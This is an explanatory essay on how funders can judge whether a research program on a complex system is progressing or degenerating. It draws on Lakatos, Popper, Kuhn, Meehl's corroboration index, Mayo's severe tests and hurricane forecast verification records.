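# How to Judge Whether a Research Program on a Complex System Is Progressing or Degenerating

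## What it means for a research program to progress or degenerate

Agencies and foundations that fund science often have to decide whether a field is making progress, which they can't tell just from how many papers it publishes or how well it trains students. Philosophers of science have worked on versions of this problem since the 1930s, and the version most useful to funders comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974). He judged research programs, which are series of theories or methods that share central commitments and that people develop over years. He called a program progressive if its changes yield new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its changes yield no new predictions or only ones that fail.

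The number of papers a research program produces is a poor measure of its progress. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) gives the example of the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals do, which many psychologists studied in the 1960s. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it in 1973 and concluded that the findings cast serious doubt on whether groups are riskier at all. After ten years of research, the original problem remained unsolved. Meehl complained more broadly that researchers in the softer parts of psychology neither refute theories nor build on them, but lose interest and move on.

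### Why one failed prediction cannot decide it

An obvious alternative is to wait for a program's predictions to fail and then drop it. The trouble is that a theory yields almost no predictions on its own. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation don't tell an astronomer what will be in the sky tonight. The astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and further assumptions about the telescope and the atmosphere. Philosophers call these additions auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, logic delivers only this much:

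1. If the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are all true, then we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. So the theory is false, or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is.

The argument does not show which assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two cases from astronomy with very different outcomes.

If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearer stars should shift slightly against more distant ones as the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other, an effect called stellar parallax. Copernicus published his Sun-centered theory in 1543, but nobody could find the shift until better telescopes revealed it in 1838. Astronomers kept the theory in the meantime, and they were right to. The false assumption was that the stars were close enough for earlier instruments to show the effect.

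The second case is Mercury. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun shifts gradually around the Sun, in a way that Newton's theory could not account for given the known bodies in the solar system. Astronomers knew this for decades but stayed with Newton, and they had some reason to. When Uranus strayed from its computed path, they had inferred an unseen planet from the discrepancy, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They applied the same idea to Mercury and searched for a planet that does not exist. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the motion.

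In both cases, a respected theory conflicted with careful observations for a long time. Someone who knew only about the failed prediction could not have told the two cases apart.

### Popper and Kuhn

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if one can specify in advance an observation that would refute it. He thought good scientists make bold guesses and then try hard to refute them. He knew that auxiliary assumptions can shield a theory from refutation, and wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He therefore wanted scientists to agree beforehand which results will count as a refutation, and not to rescue the theory afterwards with assumptions invented for the purpose. A funder could readily apply this rule by asking researchers in a field what result would make them give up their theory. But the rule would have required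 astronomers to abandon Copernicus's theory. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) added that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists were when asked what would refute their theory.

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that scientists usually work within a "paradigm", a shared framework that defines which problems to take up and what counts as a solution. When observations don't fit the framework, they blame the researcher and keep the framework. They look for a replacement only in rare periods of crisis. This describes the astronomers better than Popper's rule does, but it gives an outsider little basis for judging a field. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, read Kuhn as holding that each paradigm brings its own standards, which would make a scientific revolution "a matter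 for mob psychology". That summary is hostile, and Kuhn thought Lakatos had restated his view in other words. Still, a funder who relies on the confidence of a field's own members is in roughly the position that worried Lakatos.

### Lakatos's account

Lakatos accepted Kuhn's observation that scientists hold on to theories through many failures, and asked when they are right to do so. To answer this, he first divided a research program into two parts. The hard core consists of the central claims that the program's members decide not to give up when a test fails. In Newton's program, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt consists of auxiliary assumptions, which members change instead. Lakatos called the rule to change the belt rather than the core the program's negative heuristic, where "heuristic" means a guide to research.

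*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) illustrates the rule with an imaginary example. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's theory implies. A Newtonian proposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, calculates the unknown planet's orbit and mass, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope finds nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends a satellite to look. If the satellite finds nothing either, the Newtonian next questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments.

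Lakatos thought this described good science, because every excuse comes with something new to look for, though a reader of Popper would take it for a parody of a bad excuse. If the satellite finds the cloud, astronomers will have learned of an object that nobody had suspected. An excuse with no new testable consequence is an ad hoc change, and a program that accumulates these is in decline.

Lakatos (1970) gives the exact definitions in *Science as Successful Prediction*. They apply to a series of theories in which each theory amends the one before to deal with some anomaly, and keeps whatever its predecessor got right. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some new and unexpected fact. It is *empirically progressive* if observation also confirms some of these predictions. A program is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either.

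"New" is a demanding word here. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white will go on to find more white swans, and Lakatos gave no credit for that. A new fact has to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of what people knew before. (Philosophers have argued ever since over whether a fact that everyone already knew can ever qualify.)

The two conditions also differ in when they can be checked. Anyone can check the first as soon as a theory appears, by working out what it implies that its predecessor did not. The second depends on observation and "may take an indefinite time". Lakatos therefore asked for new predictions at every step but for confirmation only "intermittently". As soon as a theory is revised, a funder can reasonably ask what it newly predicts, but it would be unfair to demand that the prediction has already come true.

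Lakatos thought that researchers in the better programs mostly follow a plan for what to work on next and how to improve the theory, whatever anomalies turn up. He called this plan the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like Sun. His own third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both revolve around their common center of gravity. Then he added more planets, at first without any pull between them. Next he replaced the points with balls, which raised mathematical difficulties that, by Lakatos's account, delayed the *Principia* by more than ten years. After that he worked on spinning balls, the pull of planets on one another, and planets that bulge. No observation prompted the early steps. Newton already knew that each model was false and roughly what would replace it.

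The positive heuristic also limits which new predictions count in a program's favor. Without this limit, researchers could easily gain new predictions by adding an unrelated claim to a theory and counting the claim's consequences as the theory's own. Lakatos ruled this out by requiring that changes to the protective belt follow from the program's plan. A change unrelated to the program's ideas earns no credit, even if it yields a new prediction.

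### Comets, eclipses and Marxist forecasts

Lakatos's favorite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. When Newton published his theory in the 1680s, most people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, and a lesser-known theory of Kepler's held that they moved in straight lines. Neither view gave anyone reason to expect a particular comet to return. Newton's theory allowed some comets to travel in closed ellipses, and Edmond Halley used it, along with records of earlier appearances, to forecast the return of a comet with a period of about 76 years. He gave only a rough date. Lakatos exaggerated when he claimed that Halley had worked from a brief stretch of the comet's path and predicted its return to the minute, seventy-two years ahead. The comet came back at the end of 1758, after Newton and Halley had both died, and no rival theory had led anyone to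 look for it.

His other main example was the eclipse test of relativity. Einstein's theory predicts that the Sun's gravity bends light passing close to it. The distance between two stars on either side of the Sun should therefore look slightly different than it does at night, and astronomers can check this during an eclipse, when the stars become visible by day. Lakatos stressed that nobody had thought of making this comparison before.

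Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialized society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. Lakatos granted that these predictions were bold, but they failed, and Marxists then explained each failure. They used a theory of imperialism to explain rising living standards, and added further explanations for the revolution in industrially backward Russia, the uprisings in Berlin and Budapest, and the quarrel between Russia and China. Lakatos objected that Marxists devised all these explanations after the event and that none led to a successful new prediction.

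Lakatos was not a neutral judge of Marxism. In the 1940s he was a committed Stalinist who vetted university teachers for Hungary's education ministry, and he later spent three years in the regime's prisons and camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. The Marxist case therefore illustrates what he meant by degeneration, but it is weak evidence that his criterion sorts programs correctly.

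### A verdict that can change

Whether a program is progressing or degenerating is a comparative judgment. Whether a prediction counts as new depends on what rival programs and common knowledge would lead one to expect. Rejecting a program also depends on its rivals. Lakatos wrote, "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." The better theory has to explain what the old one explained, predict something more, and get some of those additional predictions right. Taken literally, this would forbid a funder to give up on a hopeless program that has no competitor. It isn't clear that Lakatos meant it so strictly, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to abandon Marxism without a replacement.

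Progress is also a matter of degree. Lakatos imagined a continuous scale with pseudoscience at zero and better theories higher up, and a program can move in either direction.

A judgment that a program is degenerating can be wrong, or at least premature. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but measurements of chlorine kept giving about 35.5. For most of a century Prout's followers blamed impure samples and invented new ways to purify them. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had tried as hard as anyone, had concluded that the idea was without foundation. The mistake was an assumption nobody had questioned, that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists worked out that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that behave alike in chemical reactions.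 With hindsight, Lakatos could conclude that there had never been a good reason to eliminate Prout's program.

Lakatos's method did worse on a dispute whose outcome was not yet known. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, applied it to research on why groups differ in average IQ score. He judged that the program that looked for environmental causes was degenerating compared with the one that looked for hereditary causes. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively from one generation to the next in many countries. Heredity could not explain the rise, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so the environmental program was now ahead.

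Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals. He said it offers no "instant rationality" and that young programs deserve lenient treatment because they may need decades to get going. Paul Feyerabend replied that a verdict has little force if it never obliges anyone to stop working on a program.

### Why complex systems are harder to judge

Nearly all of Lakatos's examples of successful research programs come from physics, and the solar system suits his test unusually well. It has few large bodies and one dominant force, and astronomers can time its motions very precisely. A complex system has many parts that act on one another, so researchers can't work out its behavior one part at a time. Four fields that study such systems will serve as test cases. Macroeconomics studies the economy as a whole, including growth, inflation and unemployment. Nutrition science studies how what people eat affects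 their bodies and health. Connectomics maps the connections between the neurons of a nervous system to explain how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behavior by what happens inside it.

Meehl listed twenty features that make the human mind hard to study scientifically, and several of them apply well beyond psychology. One is what he called nuisance variables. Experimenters like to sort variables into those they manipulate, those they hold constant, and those that vary at random and only add noise. Many variables in social and biological systems fit none of these classes. They vary systematically and affect the outcome, other variables affect them, and often nobody can tell which variable influences which. Meehl's example was the attempt to separate the effect of a family's social and economic position on a child's IQ from that of heredity.

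Complex systems also have feedback. One person's behavior changes how others behave, which changes what the first person faces next. Small differences may grow instead of canceling out, as when an unstable mass of snow tips one way rather than the other and buries a village. When small differences grow, even a correct theory can produce bad forecasts, so a failed forecast is weaker evidence against the theory than it would be in astronomy. But members of a degenerating program can use the same argument to defend it.

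The difficulties are more severe in some of the four fields than in others. An interpretability researcher can run the same network a thousand times and alter one component each time, but nobody can rerun last year's national economy with a different interest rate.

Noisy data create a less obvious problem with Lakatos's second condition. A theory in physics typically predicts a number, so better measurements make the test harder to pass, but a theory in psychology often predicts only that two groups will differ. Meehl pointed out that where everything is somewhat connected to everything else, two groups nearly always differ a little, and a large enough sample will reveal it. More data then make the test *easier* to pass, and a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of the difference has about an even chance of being right. Lakatos took up the point in a footnote, worrying that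 statistical methods in the social sciences were producing "phoney corroborations". A program can therefore accumulate confirmed predictions that give its theory little support. Reading the whole literature doesn't necessarily help. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes ten influences that distort such studies, which are usually large, of unknown size, and opposite in their effects.

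The protective belt is also very easy to adjust in these fields. Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*, illustrates the logic with one of Lakatos's own examples. A single black swan refutes "All swans are white" but not "Being a swan causes whiteness," because the causal claim has an unstated condition that no other relevant factor is at work. A defender can reply that some other factor may have turned this swan black. In a complex system some other factor is always at work, so this reply is always available, and quite often it is true. When a second laboratory fails to repeat a result, the first can say that the participants or the setting differed in some way that matters.

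Lakatos's imaginary astronomer made the same sort of reply, but had to say where the hidden planet was. We can hold other fields to that standard by having defenders name the factor they think interfered, so that somebody can test for it. Meehl would have asked for more. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of notes on another of his 1990 papers, he held that a theory is worth defending after a failed test only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. That is a sensible rule for an established program, but it is hard to reconcile with Lakatos's plea for leniency toward young ones, which have not had time to build such a record.

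## Stating the program and deciding which successes count

Meehl's rule lets researchers defend a theory after a failed test if the theory has a record of precise and unexpected successes. Anyone who applies the rule has to decide which successes belong to the program and which were unexpected enough to count. Both decisions are easy to bias in the program's favor once the results are known, so an appraiser should describe the program before looking at its results.

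### Describing the program

The description should cover the hard core, the protective belt, the positive heuristic, the rivals and the aim, which may be to predict something, to explain it or to control it. Suppose, to invent an example, that a group of ecologists studies why some shallow lakes turn green with algae in summer. The description might read:

- **Hard core:** the supply of phosphorus, a nutrient found in sewage and fertilizer, sets how much algae a lake can grow.
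- **Protective belt:** assumptions about how fast mud releases phosphorus, how much algae small animals eat, and how well satellite images measure algae.
- **Positive heuristic:** start with a lake as a well-stirred tank, then add the mud, then the animals.
- **Rivals:** the view that summer heat decides how green a lake gets, and the view that grazing animals do.
- **Aim:** to explain why some lakes turn green and others don't.

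Real programs seldom come with such a list. Lakatos admitted that one can reconstruct a hard core and a positive heuristic only with hindsight. Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, thinks Lakatos was substantially right about how science works, but points out that an appraiser without clear rules can pick whatever historical material suits the verdict, and he suggests no rules himself. He also accepts an objection from the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who showed that some Newtonians were willing to change the law of gravitation, which Lakatos had placed in the hard core. Economists still disagree about what belongs in their own field's hard core.

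Meehl seems to have expected experts in a field to know which parts of a theory are essential. In a 1992 paper, he also suggested counting how many of a theory's testable consequences depend on each of its postulates, which an appraiser can use as a check. If most of the ecologists' predictions would still follow without the phosphorus claim, then phosphorus is not at the core of their work, even if they describe it that way in grant applications.

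In the same paper, Meehl predicted that philosophers and scientists who share his realist outlook would mostly agree on which aspects of a theory matter most for its closeness to the truth. He left the prediction in the published text but added a footnote that it had "turned out to be utterly worthless". This is a warning about relying on expert intuition, and a sensible precaution is to have two people write the description separately and see where they differ.

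The description should also state which measurements the appraiser will take for granted. Lakatos imagined astronomers who test a theory of gravity on bodies that only a radio telescope can detect. If the observed positions contradict the theory of gravity, the astronomers can blame the theory of radio waves instead, so which theory the observations refute depends on which one they take for granted. Similarly, the ecologists can reasonably distrust a satellite image that contradicts their model, but they shouldn't trust the satellite only when its images fit the model.

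The aim matters because the same work can look better or worse depending on what it was for. Descartes held that a fluid whirls the planets around the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fairly rational attempt to explain the planets' motions in a way that fits Copernicus, and a much more rational one if Descartes also wanted to avoid contradicting the Church, which taught that the Earth does not move. (In his theory the Earth is at rest relative to the fluid around it.)

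A program's aim also affects how much a result must show to count as a success. Meehl compared psychology with agronomy. If an agronomist spreads potash on randomly chosen plots of corn and those plots yield more, the result practically establishes that potash increases yield, since nobody can think of another explanation worth discussing. If a psychologist correctly predicts from a theory of dreams that two groups will differ, the result establishes the difference but hardly the theory. So a simple result can be a real success for a program that aims at control and nearly worthless to one that aims at explanation. If a program's members can switch aims after seeing their results, they will usually find an aim that the results satisfy.

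### How the boundary can reverse the verdict

Suppose the ecologists published eight new predictions about shallow lakes over ten years. One came true, and they explained the seven failures afterwards. Colleagues at the same institute studied coastal waters, where they expected nitrogen to run short before phosphorus. These colleagues made twelve new predictions, and ten came true.

The same research can look degenerating or progressive depending on how the program is stated. Stated as "phosphorus controls algae in shallow lakes", the program has one success in eight and looks degenerating, but it looks progressive when stated as "nutrients control algae in all waters", which has eleven successes in twenty. An applicant who wants money to study shallow lakes will naturally describe the wider program.

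One way to choose is to ask whether the coastal predictions would still follow if the phosphorus claim were false. They would, because they rest on a claim about nitrogen, so they don't support the work on lakes. They could support a broader program whose hard core is that the scarcest nutrient sets the limit, but only if the institute committed to that claim beforehand and derived both sets of predictions from it.

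Research on consciousness faces the same difficulty, since its theories are broad and experiments can test only some of their consequences. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) proposes three Lakatosian criteria for judging such theories: the structural relevance of a prediction, its boldness, and whether the researchers predicted the result or fitted the theory to it.

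The right boundary also depends on the decision. A funder should use the narrow one when considering a grant for work on shallow lakes, and the wide one when considering whether to keep the institute open. If both boundaries seem defensible but lead to opposite verdicts, the evaluator should report both verdicts.

### When a fact counts as new

Lakatos's early papers mostly treat a fact as new if nobody knew it when the theory appeared, which philosophers call temporal novelty. This test is easy to apply, but it gives Einstein no credit for one of the most admired successes in physics. In November 1915 he derived from general relativity the part of Mercury's orbital drift that Newton's theory could not explain, about 43 arcseconds per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859, so it was not new in this sense.

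Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's, proposed a different test in 1973. He counted a fact as new for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory was designed to solve. John Worrall developed this idea into what philosophers now call use-novelty. He asked whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory, for instance to set the value of an adjustable number. Einstein did not adjust any number in his theory to fit Mercury's orbit, so the orbit counts in the theory's favor even though astronomers already knew about it. Lakatos later accepted Zahar's view.

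Use-novelty can be hard to establish, even for Mercury. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated Mercury's drift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept that version for two more years, but later listed the wrong figure among his reasons for giving it up. So he had used Mercury to help choose between theories, though not to set a number in the one he chose. Mercury still counts on Worrall's test, but whether it counts on Zahar's original wording is debatable. Historians know this much only because they have Einstein's letters and working notes. A funder would have little idea what a research group had looked at before it settled on its model.

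Musgrave wanted a test that didn't depend on biography, so in 1974 he proposed comparing a theory with its best rival. A fact counts as new if the rival does not predict it. Mercury's drift counts as new because Newton's theory with the known planets gave the wrong figure. But the result depends on which rivals the appraiser allows. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, and he chose the extra digits to fit Mercury. If Hall's law is allowed as a rival, Mercury's drift is no longer new. Worrall's test handles this case better because it gives Hall's law no credit for the drift, which Hall used to build the law.

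The accounts also disagree about the 1919 eclipse. Nobody had observed the Sun's gravity bending starlight before, so any bending was a new fact by temporal novelty. But a Newtonian theory that treats light as particles with weight also predicts bending, of about 0.87 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, while Einstein's theory predicts about 1.75. If that Newtonian theory is the rival, then under Musgrave's test Einstein's theory gets credit for predicting the amount of bending but not for predicting that light bends.

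Temporal novelty is the most practical standard for predictions about the future, because a dated record is enough to check it and nobody can build a theory from a fact that nobody knows yet. The appraiser should also ask Musgrave's question, since a rival may have predicted the same thing. For known results, the appraiser has to ask what information went into the model. This is difficult in fields where everyone studies the same few datasets, because someone who never entered a particular fact into a model may still have learned it as a student and discarded every model that contradicted it.

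### Why prediction should matter at all

A theory fits a set of observations equally well whether it came before or after them, so it isn't obvious that timing should matter. John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave the most useful reply in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They compared two researchers whose theories fit the same data. One saw only part of the data, built a theory, and correctly predicted the rest. The other saw all the data before building a theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. The second researcher may have overfitted, meaning the theory follows noise in the data as well as the real pattern. The first could have overfitted too, but then the prediction would probably have failed.

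Suppose, for example, that a quantity rises by one unit a year, from 1 in the first year to 5 in the fifth, and that imperfect instruments record 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3 in the first three years. A straight line fitted to these figures misses each of them slightly, while a quadratic curve, which has one more adjustable number, hits all three exactly. For the fifth year, the line gives 5.25 and the curve gives 9.0. The curve fits the known data better but forecasts much worse, because its extra number let it match the instruments' errors.

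On this argument, a successful prediction is valuable as evidence about how someone built the theory, so it is redundant if we can inspect the construction directly. Statisticians have ways to penalize a model for each adjustable parameter. One of the best known, the Akaike criterion, amounts to taking the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and subtracting the number of these parameters. If the second researcher chose a theory by a sound method of this sort, we have little reason to prefer the first researcher's theory. The second theory may even be better, since it rests on more data.

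Correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem when many people are predicting. If a thousand analysts each publish a guess, some will be right by luck, and a funder who hears only from those few learns almost nothing about their methods. The same is true when the new observations share a fault with the old ones. A model fitted to readings from a badly calibrated instrument will keep predicting that instrument's readings very well, including its errors.

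### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that novelty matters only so far as it makes a test hard to pass when the claim is false. On her account, data give good evidence for a claim if two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

She calls a test severe if it meets both conditions. The quadratic curve fails the second, because a quadratic can pass through any three readings taken in different years and so would have fit perfectly whatever the truth was.

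A claim can also earn credit under Mayo's standard when it earns none under use-novelty. In one of her examples, a teacher calculates the average test score of a class from every student's score. The teacher's claim about the average is built entirely from the data it is supposed to fit, but it is still very well supported, because the procedure could hardly have given that number if the average were different.

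Mayo also disagrees with Meehl. In her blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose*, she argues that a positive result can support a claim even if a negative result would not have refuted it, which she thinks Meehl and many of Popper's followers get wrong. Her point holds for a camera left in a forest for a week. If it takes a clear photograph of a rare cat, that is excellent evidence that the cat lives there, even though a week without a photograph would be poor evidence that it doesn't. This matters for young programs, whose experiments are often too weak to refute anything but may still find something.

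The severity requirement explains why so many successes in the study of complex systems are weak evidence for the theories behind them. *Appraising and Amending Theories* recounts how Meehl and David Lykken tested every pair in a set of 45 variables and found statistically significant relationships in 92 percent of the pairs. One relationship was between the shop courses boys preferred in high school and the Lutheran synod they belonged to. Tests on data like these severely test the claim that a relationship exists, but not any theory about why it exists.

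Meehl thought that for most findings in the softer parts of psychology, a group of faculty or graduate students could come up with a dozen plausible rival explanations in a morning "over coffee and Danish". A funder could try this with a program's best result. If knowledgeable outsiders can explain the result in a morning without the program's theory, the result has not tested the theory severely.

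Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, replied that a theory can earn reasonable support from several directional predictions if most of them succeed. If the predictions are independent and each has an even chance of success without the theory, the chance that at least nine out of ten succeed is about 1 percent. But predictions are often not independent. Suppose a theory implies that children from a certain kind of home will do worse on ten school tests. Family income could produce all ten results, in which case ten successes would amount to little more than one. Leventhal's reply works best for a program whose predictions concern very different situations, where no single nuisance variable is likely to account for them all.

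Applying Mayo's second condition strictly requires knowing how probable a result would be if the claim were false, but a claim about a complex system can be false in ways nobody has listed. In practice, researchers can show that a test would have caught particular errors, such as a confounding variable they measured or a fault in an instrument they checked. This is useful, but they still have to judge how severe the test was because they can't calculate it.

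### Meehl's index

Meehl did want a number. He thought a weather theory deserves little credit for predicting that it will rain sometime in April, more for naming the five days on which it rains, and a great deal for giving the millimeters that fall on each. In 1990 he proposed an index that combines how precise a prediction was with how close it came. Witte, Stanciu and Zenker (2022), in *Predicted as observed*, set out its definitions:

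- S is the range of outcomes that one would expect whether or not the theory is true. Meehl used the German word *Spielraum*, roughly "room for play".
- I is the width of the interval that the theory allows.
- D is the distance by which the observation misses the interval.
- Intolerance is In = 1 − I/S. It is high if the theory rules out most of the range.
- Closeness is Cl = 1 − D/S. It is high if the miss is small.
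- The corroboration index is C = In × Cl.

Nalborczyk explains in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* that the miss, D, is measured from the nearest edge of the predicted interval, so an observation inside the interval has D = 0. Suppose a theory predicts a score between 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the observed score is 53. The interval is 10 wide, so In is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. The miss is 3, so Cl is 1 − 3/100 = 0.97. The index is 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873. A rival theory that predicts only "above 50" is correct, but it allows half the scale, so it scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

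| Prediction | Observed | In | Cl | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 53 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.873 |
| above 50 | 53 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| exactly 45 | 53 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.920 |
| 40 to 50 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| exactly 10 | 53 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.570 |

Popper would have called the prediction of 40 to 50 a failure and "above 50" a success. Meehl thought the narrow miss was better evidence for the theory, and this seems right. To judge a whole record, he averaged the index over a theory's experiments and reported the average with the number of experiments. He also showed how to rescale the index so that a weak theory scores 0 and a strong one scores 1.

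Meehl left out sampling error on purpose. Witte and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to the standard measure of effect size, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of the individual measurements. Tighter experimental control reduces the spread, so the reported effect grows even if the difference is unchanged. A theory normally predicts the difference but not the spread. Witte and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the predicted difference divided by the observed one. If a theory predicts that a treatment will raise scores by 4 points and they rise by 5, the measure is 0.8, and a perfect prediction scores 1. This measure works only for theories that predict a specific number, and many theories of complex systems don't.

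### Where the index goes wrong

In the last row of the table, a prediction of exactly 10 was wrong by 43 points but still scored higher than a correct prediction of "above 50". The index gives so much credit for precision that a precise guess scores well almost regardless of the outcome. If outcomes are spread evenly over the scale, someone with no theory who always predicts exactly 50 will miss by 25 on average and score 0.75. Rescaling doesn't fix this if it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found the same imbalance in computer simulations, where precision influenced the index far more than accuracy did. A score is therefore uninformative until someone has worked out what a guess made without a theory would have scored on the same questions.

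People can also manipulate the range S. Its limits may come from the definition of a scale, physical facts or background knowledge, and people can disagree about background knowledge. If everyone already knew that the score would fall between 30 and 70, then S is 40 rather than 100, and the prediction of 40 to 50 drops from 0.873 to about 0.69. The appraiser should fix S before seeing the outcome and should preferably not belong to the program.

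Complex systems add the problem of hidden confounders, which more data won't solve. In Hogarty's simulations, an uncontrolled outside variable biased the index in a direction that was impossible to anticipate. Less reliable measurements lowered the scores. Larger samples made the index less erratic but hardly changed its average, so a large study with a hidden confounder will give a stable but wrong score.

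The formula also doesn't measure novelty. If three rival theories all predict 40 to 50, all three score 0.873, even though the result can't help us choose between them. A researcher who has seen the result and then "predicts" 52 to 54 scores 0.98. So the appraiser has to decide which predictions count before scoring them.

Meehl admitted that the index was rough. It is more useful as a discipline than as a measurement, because researchers must give an interval and the appraiser must state the range of plausible outcomes. He was more hopeful about track records in general. In the 1992 paper, he reported having calculated that even a crude count of successful experiments would correlate above 0.9 with how much of a theory is true. He expected correlations of 0.98 or more from better measures, but this assumed hundreds or thousands of experiments, and a funder may have only twenty.

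### When a failed test may be explained away

Meehl divided the assumptions behind a test into parts, which shows where researchers can put the blame when it fails. In the lake example, the phosphorus claim is the theory. The test also relies on supplementary theories, such as how mud releases phosphorus, and on assumptions about instruments, such as the satellite's accuracy. It further assumes that the experimenters did what they reported and that no other systematic factor was at work. This last assumption is called the *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. Meehl thought nobody had given clear rules for which part to question first, and he didn't try to supply any, but he did set conditions for defending the theory by changing another part. The theory must have "money in the bank", meaning that it has predicted things that would be very strange coincidences if it were false.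 Near misses count if the prediction was precise enough. The program must also show no clear symptoms of degeneration, and the change must meet Lakatos's requirements for a change to the protective belt.

Researchers on complex systems most often question the *ceteris paribus* clause, and Meehl warned against "gerrymandering" when they do. If the ecologists blame a failed prediction on an unusually hot summer, they have added heat to their theory and can't apply it only to the lake where the prediction failed. They have to explain why heat didn't spoil their successful prediction, or show that the lake it concerned stayed cool. They should also be able to predict which other lakes will depart from the model in the next hot year, and by roughly how much.

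Even that might not satisfy Meehl. With one success in eight, the ecologists have a weak record unless that success was remarkably precise. He would probably have told them to stop repairing the phosphorus theory, even though the heat explanation may well be true. If it is, the group that already thought heat was the main cause has a better claim to the credit.

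## Measuring a predictive track record

The ecologists' record of one success in eight is informative only because the list includes all eight predictions. Researchers in most fields keep no such list, but weather forecasters do, and they have compared their forecasts with the weather every day for decades. Weather forecasting is therefore the clearest case of measurable progress on a complex system, and a good model for scoring predictions in other fields.

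### Collecting every forecast

Forecasters consult many models, and one of them will usually get a given storm right, but people tend to remember the striking successes. When Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, in October 2026, national news outlets covered the success of an AI model from Google DeepMind. The model had pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, while conventional models had first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

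The US National Hurricane Center avoids selective memory by scoring its whole record. Every six hours, it forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the 240 forecasts that the center issued for Atlantic storms in 2025. The original forecast still counted even if a storm changed unexpectedly and forecasters issued a special advisory.

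The rules for which forecasts are scored can still hide mistakes. The center scores a five-day forecast only if the storm still existed as a tropical cyclone five days later, so wrongly expecting a storm to survive doesn't hurt a forecaster's track score. Comparisons between forecasters also have to use the same cases, or someone could look good by skipping the difficult ones. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so Cangialosi and colleagues left those storms out when they compared it with the others.

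### Choosing a baseline

In 2025 the center's Atlantic forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. To judge whether the forecasts were good, an outsider needs a baseline, a simple method that a forecast must beat to show skill. Two common baselines are climatology, which is the average for the place and date, and persistence, which assumes that things will go on as they are. The center uses a model, CLIPER5, that combines the two and contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

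The center defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than CLIPER5's. In 2025 its skill was 52 percent at 12 hours and 72 percent at 48 hours. The 48-hour forecasts were the greater achievement despite their larger errors, because a forecaster can do fairly well for the first 12 hours by assuming that a storm will keep moving as it is. A baseline also helps to correct for easy seasons. The official 96-hour errors were 14 percent smaller than their five-year average, while CLIPER5's errors were slightly larger than their own average, so the improvement did not come from easier storms.

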